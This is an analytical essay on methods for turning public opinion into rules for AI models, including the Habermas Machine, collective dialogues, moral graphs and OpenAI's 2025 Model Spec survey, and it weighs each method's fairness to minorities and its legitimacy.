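| Vaccines | 1,600 | $9,544 | 78% | 72% |

The vaccine result is the most striking because 72% of Republicans, the least favourable group, supported the rules. However, some of the clauses were easy to support. Telling users to consult a medical professional won 94% support, while offering evidence from several sides when doctors disagree won 64%. Voters had no rival policy to choose, and the participants were more excited about AI than Americans in general.

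Support for each policy also rose after people rated its clauses one by one. Konya and colleagues took this as basic evidence of deliberation, but people might equally find it awkward to reject the whole policy when they have just approved a string of popular clauses.

According to OpenAI, every session included a small group who felt strongly that it was wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions, whatever the reason. Bridging-based ranking across demographic groups does little for such people, because if they make up 10% of every age group and every party, they can't lower any group's support for a statement by much. Balanced justified representation doesn't require groups to be fixed in advance, so it would recognise them as a group, but on a slate of five statements they would have to be a fifth of the participants to be entitled to one.

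The method had a harder trial from April to July 2024, when more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders used a version of it to write joint statements, including demands to world leaders. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground Between Israeli and Palestinian Peacebuilders* (Konya, Thorburn et al., 2025) reports at least 84% agreement on each side, but peacebuilders are unusually willing to look for common ground, and the organisers call the project a case study, not research. The paper also brought the separate lines of work together, as its co-authors include Ariel Procaccia, who worked on generative social choice, and Michiel Bakker, who worked on the Habermas Machine.

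### Collecting values instead of rules

The Democratic Fine-Tuning team, which also had an OpenAI grant, thought it was a mistake to ask people for rules, because they often answer with slogans. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about how an AI model should answer difficult questions, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. The chatbot asked what people pay attention to when they make such choices themselves, and wrote up each answer as a "values card". Participants then read short stories, all written by GPT-4, about someone who moves from one value to another, and judged whether that person had become wiser. Their judgements link the cards into a "moral graph", and PageRank, the algorithm that Google used to rank web pages by their links, finds the values that people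 consider wisest in each situation. The team rejected bridging because it selects "the fat middle of wisdom", while the graph can rank a value highly even if few people started with it. In the test, 89% of participants thought the graph had placed their own value fairly. But a persuasive story from GPT-4 could sway the judgements.

### The mechanisms compared

Two of the researchers behind generative social choice have also worked on the Habermas Machine's problem of choosing one statement. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) object that the Schulze method lets a slim majority override everyone else. DeepMind found that minorities had a fair influence on average, but this doesn't guarantee a fair influence for any particular group.

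Chooi and colleagues also argue that one of the method's advantages, independence of clones, can let an offensive draft win. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral drafts, which people regard as interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. If 51% prefer the insulting draft, it wins, because the method counts the 99 neutral drafts as one. Chooi and colleagues would instead give every group a veto in proportion to its size. If 30% of participants all prefer more than 70% of the possible drafts to a given draft, that draft is rejected. The minority could easily veto the insulting draft, since it prefers the other 99%. However, the rule depends on a fair supply of drafts. If the model wrote mostly insulting ones, the minority might not prefer enough of the others to veto any of them. So far the team has tested the rule only on simulated voters.

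| | Habermas Machine | Generative social choice | Collective dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Opinions, rankings and critiques from about five people | Survey answers and ratings from 100 people | Written answers and votes from 250 to 300 people at a time |
| Output | One group statement | A slate of five statements | A policy of a dozen or so clauses |
| Treatment of disagreement | Looks for wording the group prefers, then revises it in response to critiques | Gives opposing camps their own statements in proportion to their size | Favours ideas with support in every demographic group |
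| Guarantee | A draft that beats every rival head to head wins, but minorities have no fixed protection | Balanced justified representation if the queries are perfect, and a weaker form if their errors are limited | None proved |
| Final human vote | Members choose between the first winner and the revision | New participants rate the slate but can't reject it | 1,000 new participants vote on each clause and on the whole policy |

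## From public views to model rules: OpenAI's 2025 survey and the debate over AI mediation

Participants in OpenAI's 2025 survey ranked answers that a chatbot might give, and OpenAI used the rankings to work out how the Model Spec might need to change. This took less effort from participants than the methods the company had funded two years earlier, because they did not draft rules, vote on policies or react to one another's views.

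### How the survey worked

About a third of the roughly 1,000 participants lived in the United States, and the rest lived in 18 other countries, including Mexico, South Africa, India and Japan. They all had to read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had generated to cover parts of the Model Spec where people might reasonably disagree. In one example given by Hitzig and colleagues, a user asks whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. In another, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead wants to avoid hiring them without getting sued.

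For each prompt, participants ranked four answers written by language models and gave their reasons. Most of the answers were meant to represent different opinions about the best response. Participants also rated possible criteria for a good answer on a scale from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own.

To find out which answers the Model Spec favoured, OpenAI then built the Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model that ranked the same four answers to each prompt according to the Spec. OpenAI found that people agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time when it used GPT-5 Thinking. Agreement was high on fairness, objectivity and honesty about uncertainty, but disagreement was concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

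The 80% figure is less impressive than it looks. If OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair, a ranker that chose at random would score about 50%. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranker's earlier training on human preferences probably affects how it interprets the Model Spec. Because of that training, the ranker would agree with people fairly often under almost any Model Spec. One way to check would be to have the same model rank the answers without the Model Spec and measure how far agreement falls.

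### From disagreements to new wording

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested changes, and kept those that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a reasoning model checked whether the participants' written reasons supported them.

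The researcher noticed things that the automated process missed. In one conversation, for example, the researcher inferred that participants would want the chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated process could handle responses from a million people, which is more than a researcher can read, but it depends on how the ranker interprets the Model Spec, so a different ranker might lead to different rules.

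Staff then reviewed the proposals and separated clarifications, which fitted the existing principles, from changes to those principles. OpenAI said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the chain of command. Reviewers also considered safety policy, product changes already under way, and risks that the survey could not reveal.

One change OpenAI adopted concerned political content. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), the old wording already allowed general political persuasion, as long as it did not exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group. The new wording adds that this applies regardless of topic, politician or party. OpenAI (2025) included it in the Model Spec of 27 October 2025, with the example of a user asking for a speech in favour of a candidate.

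Many participants wanted to go further and allow political content tailored to individuals. OpenAI refused because of the risk of political targeting on a large scale, as LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports. An example in the October 2025 text makes the problem clearer. A 41-year-old father says he is thinking of voting for Candidate X and asks the chatbot to change his mind. The chatbot may give him general arguments and information on the subjects he cares about, but no pitch designed for him. If it did, anyone could obtain such a pitch by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. (In its separate rules for campaigns, OpenAI also bans individualised messages, even if a person reviews each one before it goes out.)

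The refusal is reasonable, but it exposes a flaw in the survey. Someone ranking answers to the father's question sees a man who wants help with his own vote, and nothing prompts them to imagine a campaign making the same request ten thousand times. OpenAI set aside participants' preference because of consequences it had not asked them to consider.

A large share of participants also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI already intended to allow this eventually, but postponed it to do more work on safeguards. The October 2025 text still barred erotica except in contexts such as science, history and art. That text also contains an example of a chatbot criticising "conversion therapy" and guidance on indirect expressions of suicidal intent. Both fit the survey's findings, though other work at OpenAI could equally have produced them.

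### What the participants never did

OpenAI acknowledges most of the survey's weaknesses. Participants judged each behaviour in isolation, without weighing one principle against another. They didn't discuss their judgments and had little time to reflect. They never saw the final proposals, so OpenAI doesn't know whether they would have approved the new wording on politics. OpenAI concentrated on preferences that most participants shared and left the divisions between them for later research.

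The follow-up in January 2026 filled only part of this gap. Hitzig and colleagues tested whether the criteria people had written could predict how people would rank new answers. They recruited 982 people, including 685 from the original survey, and used 140 of the prompts. When two answers had different scores on the criteria, an individual preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's average ranking in about 75% of pairs, as one would expect if people disagree, since averaging smooths out their differences. The study asked participants to rank more answers but did not ask them to approve rules.

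Disagreement also tends to disappear when researchers condense the data. Hitzig and colleagues released a full list of criteria for each prompt and a short list of up to four that were popular and compatible. One prompt asks about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Its full list includes a criterion to avoid religious commentary unless the user asks for it and another to explain the Islamic context, but the short list omits both. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short lists often reflect the biases of the dominant views among participants, and rules based on them would have the same biases.

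### The case for a mediator, and the objections

Unlike the survey, the Habermas Machine has participants respond to a statement that takes account of other people's reasons and vote on its wording. Tessler and colleagues suggest uses ranging from social media and deliberative polls to party platforms, treaties and school boards, but they don't list rules for AI models. The UK tests were about public policy, so the case for using the machine on a document like the Model Spec relies on analogy.

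Some critics doubt that the Habermas Machine is suitable even for public policy. Volpe argues that optimising for consensus conflicts with Habermas's own theory, in which an agreement has authority because people reached it by giving and answering reasons. The UK tests could not confirm that participants reached agreement this way. Tessler and colleagues take a broader view of common ground, which can consist of points that people accept for the sake of the conversation without firmly believing them, or of a statement such as "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". They also say that the machine's statements are proposals, which people are free to reject.

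This defence applies better to what such a machine could do than to the version tested in the UK. That version chose drafts by predicted ranking, so a frank account of a disagreement would reach the group only if the machine predicted that members would prefer it to a vaguer draft. Still, a frank account could be very useful to a company writing defaults. Suppose a group agrees that a chatbot should mention the risks of a medical treatment but disagrees about how blunt it should be. OpenAI could make the warning a default and let users choose the tone. Users can't adjust a hard rule, so someone would still have to settle the disagreement before writing one.

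Palomo Hernández and Oleart object to value choices hidden in the machine's design and to depoliticisation, the treatment of political conflicts as technical problems. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, share the concern about design, pointing out that every method of measuring public opinion, including an ordinary poll, depends on assumptions about what makes a result representative, and that designers rarely state them. DeepMind's researchers answer that their voting rule is explicit. Anyone can inspect it, and a designer could replace it with one that gives minorities more weight.

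The answer covers only part of the machine. Tessler and colleagues found that the simulated election contributed most to the machine's success in winning endorsement. That election combines a voting rule that anyone can read with a personalised reward model whose predictions nobody can fully explain. The voting rule can be replaced, but that leaves open who gets to replace it. An engineer could decide how much weight to give a minority, a long-standing political question, by changing a setting. Publishing the setting would at least let people debate it.

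Lazar and Manuali worry about the reward model's predictions. If the model misjudges what people want, even a fair voting rule will count the wrong votes. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who use non-standard English or another language. They propose showing participants the predictions so that they can correct them, and asking questions when the model is unsure. Members' own votes limit the damage from a bad prediction but can't restore a good draft that the machine has already discarded, so participants would need to correct the predictions before the simulated election. OpenAI's survey had a similar weakness because it relied on a model's interpretation of the Model Spec, and it had no final vote to catch mistakes.

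### Honesty and scale

All of this assumes that people say what they think. A political consultant, for example, would have a reason to lie if it helped relax OpenAI's rules on persuasion. Tessler and colleagues think people might learn to manipulate the machine through repeated use, even without understanding how it works. They don't regard all strategic voting as harmful, since it can encourage people to form coalitions, but its effects are hard to predict in such a complex system. They recommend testing the machine with people who try to game it, and looking for ways to detect or discourage insincere answers.

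Larger groups create a different problem. A person can read five opinions and judge whether a group statement is fair, but with 1,000 opinions, nobody could easily tell whether the machine had made some of them up. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten. Each table would agree on a statement, and the machine would combine these statements ten at a time, then combine the ten results. People could check the statements at every level.

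This makes the process easier to inspect, but it could also leave out a minority's view. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 people share a view, three of them sit at each table, and each table's statement follows its majority. None of the 100 statements would then include their view. A minority could also decide the outcome. If people voted by majority at each level, 216 people could in theory prevail, provided that they made up six of the ten people at six of the ten tables in six of the ten clusters (6 × 6 × 6 = 216). Random seating makes this very unlikely, but it almost guarantees something close to the first case. In the UK the critique round gave minorities more weight, which might protect them here, but only if the effect held at every level.

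### Who decides

The Democracy Levels framework compares processes by how much decision-making power an organisation gives the public. OpenAI's survey ranks low by this measure because it informed a decision that staff made. In March 2026 OpenAI described public feedback as one of several things that lead to changes in the Model Spec, along with internal problems, new safety policies and new products. The record of the survey is consistent with that. In three cases, the public did not change OpenAI's position: the change on political content clarified an existing principle, the support for erotica matched what OpenAI already planned, and OpenAI turned down the request for tailored persuasion, which contradicted its principles.

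Using the Habermas Machine would not by itself change this. Its designers say its statements should not be binding, and Revel and Pénigaud warn more strongly against using such tools for binding decisions. They argue that there is no single "collective will" for a machine to find. In their view, different methods produce different reasonable accounts of what people want, which should guide public debate without ending it. They also warn that leaders might use the tools to justify decisions they have already made.

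That is good advice for a democracy, where voters can remove the representatives who decide whether to follow a non-binding recommendation, but OpenAI's users did not choose and cannot dismiss the employees who make that decision. Binding OpenAI to whatever a machine-written statement contains would be reckless, especially on hard rules about weapons or children. It would be more sensible for OpenAI to commit in advance to either adopting a group's proposal or publishing its reasons for rejecting it, and to let participants respond to those reasons. OpenAI's survey report did part of this by explaining why the company had not adopted some changes.

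It is also unclear whose views should count. Participants in the UK tests discussed policies for a country they shared, with a government that could act on their conclusions. People in Kenya and Japan who use the same chatbot may have little else in common. OpenAI's survey was international, but few people from any one country rated each prompt. About 17 people rated the criteria for each prompt. If a third of them lived in the United States, the other 18 countries had about 11 raters between them, or fewer than one each. The survey can show that people in many countries broadly agree about honesty, but not what Kenyans think about a particular answer.

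Researchers could repeat DeepMind's virtual citizens' assembly with groups in different countries and ask them about model behaviour. OpenAI would have a better reason to set one default for everyone if the groups moved towards the same answer, and a reason to offer several if they moved apart. OpenAI has raised offering several defaults as an option for future work.

### Help with thinking instead of writing

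AI could also help people prepare for a discussion and leave the group to write its own conclusions. Revel and Pénigaud proposed an AI "reflector" that would encourage people to examine their opinions and then summarise what the group thinks. The October 2026 trial by Revel and researchers at Google DeepMind and MIT, mentioned with the UK tests, tested only the first step, encouraging people to reflect.

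The participants first read a neutral briefing on one of three policies, such as the use of live facial recognition by police. For the next seven minutes, some talked to a chatbot, which asked them to explain their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and imagine how an opponent might reason. Others wrote answers to similar questions without help, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Everyone then discussed the policy by text in groups of three.

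The groups prepared by the chatbot had better discussions than the groups that had watched the video, and also better discussions than those that had reflected alone, by 0.27 standard deviations. The second comparison is more informative because it separates the effect of the chatbot from the effect of stopping to think. The benefit came from groups with people on both sides of the issue. Participants who had used the chatbot also reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them and a better understanding of those people's reasoning.

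Revel used the same model, Google's Gemma 4, to run the chatbot and to score the discussions. People might therefore have picked up habits from the chatbot that the scoring model rated highly. The scores agreed well with those from a second Google model and with human checks of 108 messages, which makes a large error less likely.

A chatbot of this kind could address the main fault in OpenAI's survey. Before people ranked answers to the father who wanted his mind changed, it could ask them what would happen if a campaign sent the same request on behalf of thousands of voters. The trial did not test this use, and it measured the quality of discussion, not of decisions. It also gives a reason for caution, because people who used the chatbot tended to change their opinions while reflecting with it, whereas the others changed theirs during the group discussion. A chatbot can influence people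 through the questions it chooses, even if it never recommends an answer. If OpenAI used its own chatbot to help the public think about OpenAI's rules, someone outside the company should write the questions.
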